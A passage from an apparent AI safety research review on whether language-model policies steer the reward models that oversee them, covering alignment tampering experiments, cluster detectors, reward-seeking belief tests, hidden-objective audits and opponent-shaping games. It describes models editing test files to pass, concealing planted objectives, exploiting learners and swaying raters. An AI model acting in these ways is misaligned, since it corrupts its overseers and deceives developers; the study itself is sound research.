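Because many comparisons can teach the same habit, developers should start with the reference policy's comparisons, replace some with flagged ones, and measure how far the reward model moves. If 99 comparisons teach a habit, removing ten lowers $\phi$ only from 0.990 to 0.989, even if the score identified all ten correctly. Adding the same ten to reference data raises $\phi$ from 0 to 0.91.

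An experiment with small reward models could settle how far to rely on the scores. Researchers would train a policy to have a known habit, as Hahm and colleagues did, and prepare versions in which 1%, 10% or 50% of its answers show it. For each version, they would train five reward models on each of five datasets:

- the reference policy's comparisons
- the tested policy's comparisons
- reference comparisons with a tenth replaced by the tested policy's highest-scoring ones
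- the same, with the replacements chosen at random from the tested policy's comparisons
- the same, with the replacements chosen by keyword

That comes to 75 reward models for one scoring method, or fewer if the versions share a reference group. The experiment looks feasible with reward models as small as those of Wolf and colleagues. It should also include a version in which the habit appears equally often in winning and losing answers. The habit would then be visible in the data but would not train the reward model to favor or penalize it, so a useful score would not flag it.

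No one appears to have published such an experiment. If the high-scoring comparisons changed the reward model more than the random and keyword selections did, however common the habit was, developers could reserve retraining for policies with flagged answers. If they did so only when the habit was rare, developers would still need to retrain on whole sets of answers at regular intervals to catch common habits.

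## Whether steering requires that the model aim at it

A retraining experiment can show that a policy changed its reward model without showing why the policy wrote what it did. On one view, such a change counts as steering because of its effect on the overseer, whatever caused it inside the policy. On another, a model steers its overseer only if it acts in order to produce the effect, so a habit that training happened to produce doesn't count, even if it shifts the reward model.

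One good reason to require an aim is that a definition based on effect alone would cover every policy in iterated RLHF, not just the dangerous ones. Developers retrain the reward model on each policy's answers in order to change it. Knowing whether a policy has an aim also helps predict how it will respond if developers block one route of influence. A policy that aims for a more lenient overseer has a reason to look for another route, while one with a mere habit will carry on as before. However, a skewed reward model does the same damage whether or not the policy meant to skew it.

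### Steering by a policy that knows nothing about it

Hahm and colleagues call this kind of damage *alignment tampering*, in which a model influences the comparisons that developers use to train it, and training then reinforces an unwanted behaviour. In their keyword experiment, the policy's better answers tended to contain "AI", so the reward model learned to favour the word and reinforcement learning spread it to nearly every answer. The policy did not need to know that it was in training for this to happen.

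To create the correlation, the researchers fine-tuned the policy on answers written by GPT-4.1-mini. They told GPT-4.1-mini to make the keyword answers accurate and safe, and to make the others urge the user to do something harmful without a warning. The fine-tuned policy used the keyword in 42.4% of its answers to prompts containing "can you" and in 11.8% of its answers to other prompts. GPT-4.1, ranking four answers at a time, gave keyword answers an average rank of 1.73 and the others 2.59. Human raters also preferred keyword answers. Twenty crowdworkers judged about 1,000 sets of answers. They chose a keyword answer as the best and one without the keyword as the worst in 36.05% of the sets, and did the reverse in 1.31%.

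Few ordinary habits would come with such a large difference in quality, but a much smaller difference was enough. When answers with the keyword were only slightly better than those without it, best-of-16 selection still raised their share from 11.0% to 33.2%. When the two kinds were about equally good, the share did not rise. The trigger phrase was unnecessary, since keyword use also rose from 45.4% to 97.2% in a policy that used the keyword on any prompt.

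The method also worked with nine other habits, including promoting Nike, praising militarism and expressing a wish to stay in operation. The last example is a reason to be careful about inferring aims from text, because a policy can teach its overseer to reward talk of self-preservation when someone has merely trained the policy to talk that way.

Hahm and colleagues distinguish alignment tampering from reward tampering, in which a system alters its reward in order to score higher. They say it is still an open question whether alignment tampering arises in ordinary training, since they built the correlation themselves. An adversary could also build one by manipulating training data. The steering would then serve the adversary's aim, and a test of the policy's own aims would not find it.

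### How much of the growth came from the overseer

A habit can spread during training even if the overseer does not change. Hahm and colleagues repeated best-of-N selection with four outside reward models that had never learned from the policy's answers. When two answers differed mainly in whether they contained the keyword "AI", these models scored the one with it higher in only 12.9% to 30.3% of cases. The keyword still spread because the policy's answers containing it were better in other ways.

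The toy experiment in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* helps to explain this. It tracks a trait with the Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology and relates a trait's growth to its covariance with reproductive success. In training, reward takes the place of reproductive success. If a share $p$ of answers has the trait, the covariance is

$$p(1-p)\,(\bar r_1 - \bar r_0)$$

where $\bar r_1$ and $\bar r_0$ are the average rewards of answers with and without it. The gap between these averages can come from the quality of the answers or from the reward model's liking for the trait itself. Only a liking that the reward model acquired from the policy's answers is evidence of steering.

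The scores that Hahm and colleagues publish can be used to divide the gap roughly into two parts. The first part is how much each reward model adds for the keyword, measured on matched pairs with similar content. Subtracting this from the gap on the policy's own answers leaves the part due to other differences. Each reward model has its own scale, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

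| Reward model | Gap on the policy's answers | Gap on matched pairs | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's comparisons | 8.48 | 0.61 | 7.87 |
| Skywork-Reward (outside) | 31.06 | −4.52 | 35.58 |
| SARM (outside) | 0.09 | −0.03 | 0.12 |
| URM (outside) | 6.54 | −1.57 | 8.11 |
| QRM (outside) | 1.02 | −0.36 | 1.38 |

Only the reward model trained on the policy's comparisons adds points for the keyword, so only that model shows signs of steering. The keyword accounts for just 0.61 of its 8.48 points, so nearly all the initial pressure towards the keyword would have existed even if the policy had never influenced the overseer. The learned preference may matter more later in training, when most answers are good and differ less in quality.

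A further experiment comes closer to isolating the overseer's contribution. The researchers took two clean models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, whose keyword answers were no better than their other answers, and trained them against reward models built from the tampering policy's comparisons. The keyword rate rose from 10.0% to 21.4% for Qwen and from 11.0% to 15.0% for Llama. The tampering policy thus influenced other models through the reward model, but the effect was much smaller than in the main experiment. Training the same clean models against a reward model built from ordinary comparisons would show whether some of the rise would have happened anyway.

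The researchers added pairs with a keyword winner and a keyword-free loser to an ordinary preference dataset. When these pairs made up only 5% of the data, they amplified the keyword about as much as the original tampered dataset had. Averaging several reward models did not prevent the effect. WARM, which averages the weights of reward models trained with different settings, scored the keyword version higher in 96.8% of matched pairs, compared with 76.9% for a single reward model. Averaging reduces differences between training runs, but all these runs used the same skewed comparisons.

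Repeated retraining eventually slowed the keyword's spread. In a five-round version of iterated RLHF, the keyword spread as quickly in the second and third rounds as in the first, but much more slowly by the fifth. By then, 64.52% of the pooled pairs had the keyword in both answers, up from 3.12%, and a reward model can't learn from such pairs whether to favour it. However, the quality of the answers also rose more slowly in the fifth round.

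A habit has the most influence when half of a policy's answers show it, because two answers are then most likely to differ in it. If a share $p$ of answers show the habit, two independent answers differ in it with probability $2p(1-p)$, which peaks at one half when $p$ is one half and falls to zero when every answer has the habit. Developers who measure the effect only once nearly every answer has the habit may therefore find that the latest answers no longer shift the overseer, although earlier ones already shifted it.

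### Looking for two clusters of answers

Hahm and colleagues also propose a detector. Their policy writes two distinct kinds of answer when a prompt contains the trigger, and the reward model scores one kind higher. The detector looks for this pattern in four steps:

1. Sample 512 answers to one prompt and record a language model's internal representation of each.
2. Divide the answers into a higher-scoring and a lower-scoring half, using the reward model.
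3. Use 256 of the answers to find the direction in the representations that best separates the two halves.
4. Project the remaining 256 onto that direction and apply the *dip test*, a statistical test of whether a distribution has more than one peak.

Any set of answers can be split into halves by score, but if quality varies smoothly, the projected answers should form one hump. Two humps suggest two separate kinds of answer.

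At a threshold of $p < 0.01$, the test flagged 50 of 200 prompts for the tampering policy and two for an ordinary fine-tuned model, which is the number expected by chance. The separation looks clear, but it comes from one model of each kind.

The detector was less successful at identifying which prompts set off the behaviour. Its AUROC was 0.74, so a prompt with the trigger had a 74% chance of looking more suspicious than a prompt without it. Hahm and colleagues report a false positive rate of 56%, but this is the share of flagged prompts that lacked the trigger, whereas the usual definition is the share of trigger-free prompts that were flagged. Their precision of 0.44 and recall of 0.56 imply that the detector flagged about 22 of 39 prompts with the trigger and 28 of 161 without it, which gives a false positive rate of about 17% by the usual definition.

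The most common two-word phrase in the flagged prompts was "can you", with 28 occurrences, but "of the" occurred 27 times, so these counts alone would not identify the trigger. An auditor who didn't already know it would need to compare each phrase's frequency in flagged and unflagged prompts.

The detector has a more basic limitation as a test for steering, because it examines the policy's answers and their scores without comparing the overseer with any baseline. The outside reward models also scored the keyword answers higher, so the same two clusters could appear with an overseer that had never seen the policy. A policy that sometimes refuses a request and sometimes complies might also produce two clusters. And once reinforcement learning has put the keyword in every answer, only one cluster remains. The test is probably most useful for screening the policy that supplies the comparisons,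 before training begins.

### Wanting reward and getting it

If steering requires an aim, detecting it means finding out why a model behaves as it does. The closest work concerns *reward-seeking*, which Højmark and colleagues define as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) distinguishes this from reward-hacking, which means taking actions that the designers did not intend but that earn high reward. A boat in a racing game that spins in circles to collect points is reward-hacking but not reward-seeking, because it has no concept of reward. A language model that could rig its unit tests, but refrains because it thinks a grader would probably notice, is reward-seeking without reward-hacking.

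A model can steer its overseer without seeking reward, as the keyword policy did, and can seek reward without steering, for example by exploiting a frozen overseer. To aim at steering, a model would need some idea of how its overseer learns, as well as what the overseer currently rewards.

Reading a model's written reasoning can reveal such ideas, but not reliably. Højmark and colleagues tested two checkpoints from OpenAI's o3 training run and found explicit reasoning about graders in 30–32% of transcripts, but final actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. They also cite an Anthropic report on Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the model's internal activations detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even though neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading.

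### Testing for an aim by changing beliefs

A model that acts for the sake of reward should act differently if it comes to believe that something else earns reward. Højmark and colleagues relied on this in their belief test of o3. To plant each belief, they used a set of roughly 4,600 synthetic news articles, textbooks and other texts. These describe what a grader rewards but not how any model behaves, because the model might otherwise imitate the behaviour it had read about.

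Planting one belief in a model is not enough to show that it is seeking its grader's approval. Suppose a model reads that its grader likes list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python, and starts to write more of them. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* that the model may have inferred that users like them too, or may just have been reminded that comprehensions exist. In early trials, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favored comprehensions, concluded that the leadership would endorse the law, and started using them.

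The researchers therefore set the grader against another authority. One copy learns that the grader $G$ prefers a feature $f$ while the developer $D$ prefers the opposite, and the other copy learns the reverse. The measure is

$$\text{grader gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

where $R$ is how often each copy's output has the feature. A model that follows its developer has a negative gap, and one that ignores both has a gap of about zero.

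A gap in percentages can mislead when a behaviour is already very rare or very common, so the researchers also compare log-odds, the logarithm of $R/(1-R)$. In the promise-breaking test, the gap was 78 percentage points for the late o3 checkpoint and 16 for the early one, or about 4.2 and 0.7 in log-odds. The dependence is much stronger late in training on either scale.

Before reading any documents, the late checkpoint broke its promise about as often as the copy that learned to expect a reward for completing the task. Most of the gap between the two copies therefore came from the one that learned to expect a reward for honesty. In the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate of broken promises, perhaps because reading about honesty made it more salient. Such effects would look like a response to the grader in a before-and-after comparison, and comparing two copies helps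 to remove them.

### How well the belief test works

Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, that they had trained to please a grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the test identified the right authority each time. For instance, the version trained to please the grader favoured the grader over users by 81 points. On three other kinds of task, however, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The original gpt-oss-120b already favoured graders, and the researchers think their training had not fully reversed this. That is plausible, but someone who didn't know the model's history would have drawn the wrong conclusion from these results.

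They then tested four checkpoints of the o3 run with three neutral choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. For each checkpoint they fine-tuned 36 copies, covering every pair among four authorities, and averaged the results over 14 evaluations. The gaps in favour of the grader grew from the early checkpoints to the late ones, while the gaps between other authorities, including an invented European law as a control, changed comparatively little. The rise was clear on some kinds of task and uncertain on others, but the control makes it unlikely that later checkpoints had just become more responsive to authority in general.

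A useful independent check came from two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained with reinforcement learning on coding tasks. Both had learned to pass by editing the test files. The average gap for list comprehensions was 86 points in the trained version of gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 in the original, and 15 points in the trained version of Kimi K2.5, compared with 2. The documents never mentioned test files, so the models seem to have learned something more general from the training than how to edit them.

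*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the method to published checkpoints of Olmo 3, an open model, from before and after reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, and found no such effect. This was a course project by one person, but the o3 result also comes from a single training run. Olmo's training may not have produced reward-seeking, or the documents may not have changed what the model believed when it wrote code. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe many times, and they say that a null result on a new model could mean that the recipe needs more work.

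### Why training might spread an aim

Tracking what a grader wants helps on almost any task, whereas a trick for one kind of coding problem helps only with that kind. *Physics of RL* turns this contrast into a toy model and hypothesizes that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In the model, enough diversity lets reward-seeking reasoning dominate by the end of training, even if it is very rare at first. Each tenfold drop in its initial probability multiplies the diversity required by a roughly constant factor. Developers train on varied tasks to produce capable general models, so if real training resembles the toy model, they can't easily avoid the pressure toward reward-seeking.

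Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a way to test such arguments by measurement. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the training pressures that make a model's traits more or less common. The researchers verified it in experiments across different reinforcement-learning pipelines and models.

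If varied training does favour reward-seeking, the line between an effect and an aim is less sharp. A tendency to reason about graders can spread because it correlates with high reward, just as the keyword did, giving the model an aim that nobody planned. But this process explains an interest in the current grader better than an interest in future ones. When each update treats the reward model as fixed, answers that make the next reward model more lenient earn no extra reward for it. An aim to steer would have to arise some other way, for instance if a model generalised from wanting reward in the current round to wanting it in later rounds.

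### Auditing a model for what it believes about its overseer

The belief test can only measure the effect of beliefs that researchers think to plant, whereas an audit looks for beliefs that a model already has. *Diff Mining* (2026) describes an auditing game that Marks and colleagues ran in 2025. They trained a model to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, trained it further to hide them, and asked researchers to discover its hidden objective. One belief was that reward models favour recipes containing chocolate, even where chocolate is inappropriate. Another was that they penalise nullable types, a feature of the programming language Kotlin. According to Højmark and colleagues, models with planted beliefs of this kind act on them.

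*Diff Mining* later examined the same kind of model, using differences in logits (the raw scores a model gives each possible next word) to find what fine-tuning had taught it. The words most strongly associated with the hidden objective included "Kotlin", "chocolate" and "AI", the last of which points to the theme that the 52 beliefs share. The method found these traces even though the model had been trained to conceal them, which gives it an advantage over simply asking the model.

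A list of words identifies topics but doesn't establish a motive. The model in the auditing game also believed that reward models had fixed preferences, which it could exploit but had no reason to change. An audit for steering would look for beliefs about how an overseer learns, such as which answers go into the next round of training. Finding such beliefs would show researchers which ones to vary in a belief test, but it would not prove that the model aims to steer, since a model can know about retraining without caring about it.

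### A belief test for future overseers

The existing test measures whether a model obeys its present grader. A version for steering would hold the present grader's preferences fixed and vary only what the model believes about the next grader. No part of the design proposed below has been tried on an overseer's future updates.

Researchers would fine-tune two copies of a model. Both would learn that the current grader scores list comprehensions and ordinary loops equally, and that developers will soon retrain it on the answers it is now grading. The first copy would also learn that retraining on comprehensions makes the grader more lenient about everything, while loops have no such effect. The second copy would learn the reverse. If $R$ is the share of answers that use comprehensions, the measure is

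$$\text{steering gap} = R(\text{comprehensions soften}) - R(\text{loops soften})$$

A model that optimizes only for its current score, or for the quality of its code, has no reason to treat the two cases differently. A positive gap would mean that the model's behaviour depends on what it predicts its overseer will learn.

The main confound is that each copy is trained on more text about the consequences of one feature and might use that feature because it has become more salient. Researchers could check by training two more copies on documents in which the feature makes the next grader stricter. Salience would still increase the feature's use, but a model aiming for leniency should now avoid it. Researchers should also include in the documents that developers regard the added leniency as a fault. Otherwise a model might use the softening feature on the assumption that developers want it.

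To measure how strong the aim is, experimenters could vary the penalty for steering that the documents describe. One version could say that the current grader takes one point off for the softening feature, another two points, and another five. The penalty at which the gap disappears shows roughly how much present reward the model would give up. Krueger and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma also tests whether a model sacrifices present reward, but it trains the model in the test environment, while this version would test a trained model's existing aims.

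The test would need to be validated separately on two models, one trained to influence later graders and another trained to please only the current one. It also requires more of a model than the original test does, because the model has to remember the planted fact while writing code, believe it, and work out what follows from it. A null result would therefore be even harder to interpret. A positive result would not show why the model wants a lenient grader. It might value future reward for its own sake or want to protect some other goal from further training.

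### What a detector should look for

If steering is defined by its effect, a detector has to compare the overseer with a baseline. It would rightly flag the keyword policy, whatever that policy knew. Developers must also judge which changes are unwanted, because a reward model also changes when it learns to recognise better answers. They could correct an unwanted change by collecting comparisons in which the habit also appears in worse answers, so that it no longer predicts which answer is preferred.

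If an aim is necessary, the detector has to examine the policy, and it can do so before any overseer has learned from it. It could catch a model whose attempts at steering have failed so far, which a comparison of overseers would miss. But it would not flag the keyword policy or a reward model that prefers "AI" in three out of four matched pairs. Rebalancing the data would also be a poor remedy for a model that has the aim, because the model could switch to a habit that the developers had not thought to balance.

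The effect on an overseer is a better guide to whether it is still reliable than the policy's aim, since the keyword experiment shows that an overseer can go wrong even when the policy has no aim. The aim matters more for deciding whether to trust the policy with the next overseer. Developers who find an unwanted shift should therefore correct the overseer without waiting to learn whether the policy aimed at the shift, then test for that aim before letting the policy supply more training data.

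## Whether foresight about the overseer's learning does harm or good

Developers can choose whether training gives a policy credit for how its answers affect the next reward model. A foresighted policy gets this credit, while a myopic policy does not and so gains nothing by changing its overseer. Researchers disagree about which is safer. Some expect a foresighted policy to learn to change its overseer if doing so can earn reward. Others find that iterated training goes wrong because standard algorithms leave out the policy's effect on the next reward model.

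### The case for myopia

Farquhar and colleagues withheld this credit in MONA and in their path-specific objectives. Developers who withhold it don't need to predict how the overseer will learn or know what people truly prefer. Withholding it matters more as models improve, since a more capable policy will probably find ways to get more reward by changing an overseer.

It is also hard to reward only the good kind of foresight. A policy can raise its future scores by making the reward model more accurate about its good answers or more lenient about its bad ones, and an objective that rewards higher future scores rewards both.

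### Alignment collapse

The case against myopia starts from the errors that every reward model makes. Gauthier and colleagues split the score of an answer into its true worth $U$ and an error $\epsilon$, so the ordinary policy gradient has two parts:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[r_\phi] = \nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[U] + \nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[\epsilon]$$

The algorithm can't tell the parts apart, so it also moves the policy toward answers that the reward model overrates. These tend to be unlike anything in the reward model's training data. Retraining corrects their scores, but by then the policy has shifted to other overrated answers. Gauthier and colleagues call the resulting failure *alignment collapse*. They also write that retraining reinforces the errors, but this is harder to accept if the labels are truthful, and the policy's repeated shift to new errors is a more convincing explanation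 of the failure.

In the simplest simulation, the policy outputs 50 numbers, of which people care about three. True worth peaks when each of the three equals 2, but the reward model is linear and can't represent a peak. Over 300 rounds, the myopic policy put more and more into the 47 irrelevant numbers while the true worth of its output fell. A policy with the foresighted correction stayed close to the ideal. In a second simulation, which used a small neural network as the reward model, the myopic policy approached the best output and then drifted away, while the foresighted policy converged on it.

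Myopia only partly caused the collapse. When the researchers enlarged the network's two hidden layers from 32 units each to 256, the collapse largely disappeared, although the policy was still myopic. Training the reward model on all past data also brought the myopic policy close to the optimum, but increasing the number of stored examples from 1 to 500 did not reliably help. Wolf and colleagues similarly found that pooling the comparisons from every round greatly reduced overoptimisation in language models. Developers can therefore reduce collapse without rewarding a policy for its influence. It is less clear whether they can eliminate it, because any reward model for language will probably represent people's preferences imperfectly.

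### Learners that anticipate each other

Most of the evidence about how foresighted learners affect other learners comes from research on games. The early results were encouraging. Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA, which differentiates through the other agent's next update, in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, each player loses 1 point if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector loses nothing and the cooperator loses 3. The agents remembered only the previous round, so a strategy consisted of five probabilities, one for the opening move and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round.

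Two naive learners, each treating the other as fixed, ended up defecting and averaged −1.98 per round. Two LOLA agents averaged −1.06, close to the −1 they would get from full cooperation. They usually learned tit-for-tat, cooperating at first and then copying the other player's last move.

When a LOLA agent played a naive learner, the LOLA agent averaged −1.28 and the naive learner −1.54. The naive learner got less than the agent shaping it, but more than the −1.99 it would have averaged against another naive learner. Looking further ahead did not help against LOLA. An agent that anticipated a LOLA update averaged −1.17 and its LOLA opponent −1.14, while two LOLA agents in the same experiment averaged −1.04 each.

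Later work showed that mutual shaping can also leave both agents worse off. Letcher and colleagues imagine two riders on a tandem, facing opposite ways, who push on the pedals with forces $x$ and $y$. Their costs are

$$(x + y)^2 - 2x \quad \text{and} \quad (x + y)^2 - 2y$$

Each rider prefers to pedal forwards, but both suffer if their efforts conflict. Ordinary learners settle where $x + y = 1$, and if they push equally hard, each has a loss of 0. With a step size of 0.1, the LOLA formula instead takes them to $x + y = 1.33$, where each has a loss of 0.44, because each rider pushes harder, expecting the other to give way.

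Researchers suspected that the problem came from LOLA's assumption that the other agent is naive, which is false when both use LOLA. In *COLA*, Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022) trained pairs of update rules that predict each other correctly. These rules converged over a wider range of step sizes, but the paper proves that even with correct predictions, they can move agents away from a stable solution. Letcher and colleagues had more success by weakening the shaping term whenever it threatened convergence, and their agents still learned tit-for-tat.

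This instability should be less of a problem in iterated RLHF, where the reward model fits its data without anticipating the policy. It could return if developers combined a foresighted policy with a reward-design method that also anticipates the policy, such as Chakraborty and colleagues' PARL.

### Shaping over many updates

LOLA looks one update ahead and requires a model of how the other agent learns. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) introduced M-FOS, a method that removes both limits. M-FOS treats each episode of a game as a single move in a longer game. An outer policy chooses how to play an episode, the opponent learns from it, and the outer policy chooses again. Training maximises the outer policy's total return over the sequence, which in the simpler games included 100 opponent updates. The outer policy can be trained with ordinary reinforcement learning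 or a genetic algorithm, without differentiating through the opponent's learning.

M-FOS, a shaper with a longer view, treated naive learners much worse, exploiting them almost as fully as possible. It exploited LOLA agents too. In the prisoner's dilemma it learned *extortion*, a strategy that makes cooperation the opponent's best response while the extortioner takes most of the benefit. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), once the opponent cooperated consistently, M-FOS began to switch between extortion and outright defection. But two M-FOS agents learned to cooperate with each other and scored higher than two LOLA agents. To get this result, Lu and colleagues first trained each agent against naive learners, then gradually replaced those with the other M-FOS agent.

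M-FOS needs no access to its opponent's learning rule. This matters for detection because a policy might likewise learn by trial and error to shift a reward model without access to its parameters, provided that training rewards the policy over several rounds of retraining the reward model.

Khan, Willi and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, simplified M-FOS into Shaper, a single recurrent network that keeps its memory while the opponent updates. They trained it against naive learners in larger games. In a grid version of the prisoner's dilemma, Shaper earned 22.44 per episode and its partner 21.49, while naive learners paired with each other earned roughly 5.6 to 7 each. In the Coin Game, where players score by collecting coins but lose points when the other player takes coins of their colour, Shaper earned 4.63 and its partner −3.35. The same method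 greatly benefited its partner in one game and exploited it in the other. Khan and colleagues warn that simple strategies are enough for shaping in the Coin Game, where a shaper with no memory exploited its partner even more. Success in that game therefore does not prove that an agent is tracking how another one learns.

Foresight can also help when every agent has it. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (Duque, Ciuca and colleagues, 2026) simulates companies and investors under climate risk. Its method, Advantage Alignment, makes an agent more likely to take actions that benefit the others when its own recent actions have gone well. This produced more total wealth than ordinary PPO. The researchers made spending on climate mitigation 70 times as effective as in the original simulation, because otherwise individual and collective interests barely conflicted.

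### One language model training another

The clearest warning comes from *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025), which adapted these methods to Gemma-2-2b, a small open model, and called the result ShapeLLM. Two copies of the model, an opponent and a shaper, played simple games by writing one token per move. The opponent updated with PPO after every episode of 20 rounds. The shaper updated only after five episodes, to maximise its total reward across all of them. Its prompt contained the last pair of moves and a running count of every outcome.

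| Game | Each player without shaping | Shaper | Shaped opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a bonus to the shaper for mutual cooperation | 1.00 | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, a player that always defects earns at least 1 per round. The opponent earned 0.10, so it had learned to keep cooperating with the shaper, which almost always defected. The shaper first cut its own cooperation sharply, then held it at a level that kept the opponent cooperating, and then slowly reduced it further. It also succeeded against opponents that initially cooperated only about a quarter of the time.

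In the stag hunt, both players do best by hunting a stag together, but a player who tries it alone gets nothing. Without shaping, 90% of runs settled on hunting hares, the safer but worse option. The shaper led its opponent to the better outcome in every run. In these experiments, the shaper used its foresight to exploit the other learner when it could profit at that learner's expense, and to help it when their interests coincided.

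Raters' labels serve much the same purpose for a reward model as payoffs do in these games. A reward model large enough to fit the labels learns to match them, so a policy can't teach it to keep misjudging answers that raters continue to label correctly. But the policy can influence which answers raters see, and it may be able to change how they judge. The game results are therefore most worrying for human raters, who may learn the wrong lesson from what they read.

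Developers could also create a shaper by accident. If they keep the run with the best final score, their selection spans several rounds of retraining, as the shaper's training does. Krueger and colleagues designed context swapping to weaken this kind of outer loop.

### More information without more influence

The shaper had more information than its opponent, and that alone might have explained its success. Garcia Segura and colleagues tested this with two naive learners, one of which also received a running count of outcomes in the current episode. Both learners still earned 1.00 in the prisoner's dilemma and stayed near zero in matching pennies.

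Chicken produced an apparent exception because the models started out biased toward the outcome that favoured the better-informed player. Each player can swerve or go straight, and a player who goes straight while the other swerves earns 3 to the other's 1. The better-informed learner averaged 2.60 and its opponent 1.38, which looked like shaping. Changing the letters that stood for the opponent's moves reversed the bias, and the better-informed learner then earned 1.00 and its opponent 3.00. A ShapeLLM agent facing the same opponent still earned close to 3. More random seeds would not have exposed the initial bias, because every run shared it.

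A test for steering could go wrong in the same ways. If a policy that can read its past grades gets higher scores every round, it may be changing the reward model or learning what the reward model already scores highly. A fair comparison would use a second policy that reads the same grades but gets no credit for later rounds. Developers should also repeat the test with reward models that start with different preferences, in case the first one was already drifting in the policy's favour.

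The better-informed learner's counts restarted after each episode, while the shaper's continued across episodes, so this control doesn't separate the effect of the shaper's longer memory from the effect of training on the total reward. Testing a naive learner with continuing counts would show how much each contributed to the shaper's success.

### Foresight as a correction for reward models

Gauthier and colleagues also tested foresight on a language model, with Llama-3.2-1B as the policy. They trained only the final scoring layer of the reward model. The policy wrote eight short answers to each of 500 prompts, and they trained it to imitate the highest-scoring one. Standard training used only the reward model's score, while the foresighted versions added the simplified steering bonus as a correction.

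One version computed this correction from the preferences of a frozen model that stood in for raters, and the other estimated it from recent changes in the reward model. A separate model, Qwen3.5-9B, then compared the trained policies' answers to 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
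| With access to true preferences, against standard training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.22% |
| Without access, against standard training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.63% |
| With access, against without access | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.78% |

These results have the same problem that the ShapeLLM control was meant to address. The version with access queried the stand-in rater about all eight answers before choosing one, while standard training chose without querying it. That extra information may explain much of the 63%. The version without access is the fairer test, and its advantage is small, with a win rate of 52.5% if ties count as half a win. This result would be unlikely by chance if only the questions varied ($p = 0.03$), but each policy comes from a single training run, so another seed could change it.

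The stand-in rater is another reason for doubt. It was a frozen copy of the model from which the policy started, and it scored each answer by the probability it assigned to that answer. A correction based on its preferences may therefore have worked partly by keeping the policy close to its starting point, as a KL penalty does. The published comparisons don't include the starting model, which would have helped to check this. The judge also had instructions to penalize confident falsehoods, and in the published examples the version with access sometimes avoided these by declining to answer, for instance when asked what percentage of the brain people use.

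The correction did not visibly reduce general knowledge, since all three policies scored about 49% on a broad test of academic subjects. The correction seems promising for small models, but the experiment gives only weak evidence that foresight itself caused the improvement. The experiment also can't show what happens when a policy persuades its raters, because a frozen model doesn't change in response to a policy's outputs.

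### When raters can be swayed

In the padding example, the reward model at first scores an honest answer at 1 and a padded one at 2. If the policy does not yet pad, and raters put a value of $v$ on a padded answer, the steering term works out as $2v - 4$:

| Raters' value for a padded answer | Ordinary gradient | Steering term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (truthful) | +1 | −2 | −1 |
| 1.5 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
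| 2 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| 3 | +1 | +2 | +3 |

The steering term changes sign when the raters' label crosses 2, the score the reward model already gives. Foresight therefore discourages the policy from giving an overrated answer if raters would lower its score, and encourages the policy to give it if they would raise the score further. The answer's true worth matters only through its effect on the labels.

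A myopic policy pads in every row, so the only extra harm from foresight here is faster padding. But foresight can determine whether a policy pads at all when padding is penalised. Suppose raters value padded answers at 3, and developers subtract 2 points for each one. A myopic policy then has a gradient of $1 - 2 = -1$ and never starts to pad. A foresighted policy has a gradient of $3 - 2 = +1$ and settles at padding one third of its answers. By then the reward model gives an honest answer 1.33, and a padded one earns only 0.67 after the penalty. The policy keeps padding because the raters' reaction to padded answers raises the scores of all its answers. Its average is 1.11, compared with 1 for a policy that never pads. Supporters of myopia fear this behaviour, in which a policy gives up reward on some answers to make its overseer more generous.

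Raters may also change gradually. Suppose there is no penalty and raters value padding at $1 + 2p$, where $p$ is the share of padded answers they have been reading. The raters begin truthful, so a foresighted policy that follows its local gradient will not start to pad. Myopia does not protect raters in this case, because a myopic policy ends up padding every answer and by accident persuades them to value padding at 3. But a policy that searches many rounds ahead, as M-FOS does, could discover that full padding eventually earns an average score of 3 instead of 1. A policy that follows its local gradient, including its effect on the raters, could also discover this if it already pads more than about 8% of its answers.

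These examples settle part of the dispute. If labels come from a reliable checker, such as good tests for code, persuasion can't change them, and a foresighted correction should mostly discourage a policy from exploiting the reward model's errors. But if labels come from people whom the policy can impress, developers can't assume that the correction will push the policy in the right direction. In that case, a larger reward model trained on all past comparisons is the safer remedy for collapse, because it doesn't reward the policy for its influence. It still doesn't protect raters from whatever a myopic policy happens to write.

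### An experiment with raters who can change

To find out which approach is better in a given setting, researchers could repeat the language-model experiment with simulated raters. Each rater would have known preferences and an adjustable susceptibility to one habit, such as padding or flattery. Some would react to the habit at once, and others only after reading many examples. An untouched copy of each rater would judge the final policies.

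They would train five kinds of policy on several seeds each:

- a myopic policy with the standard reward model
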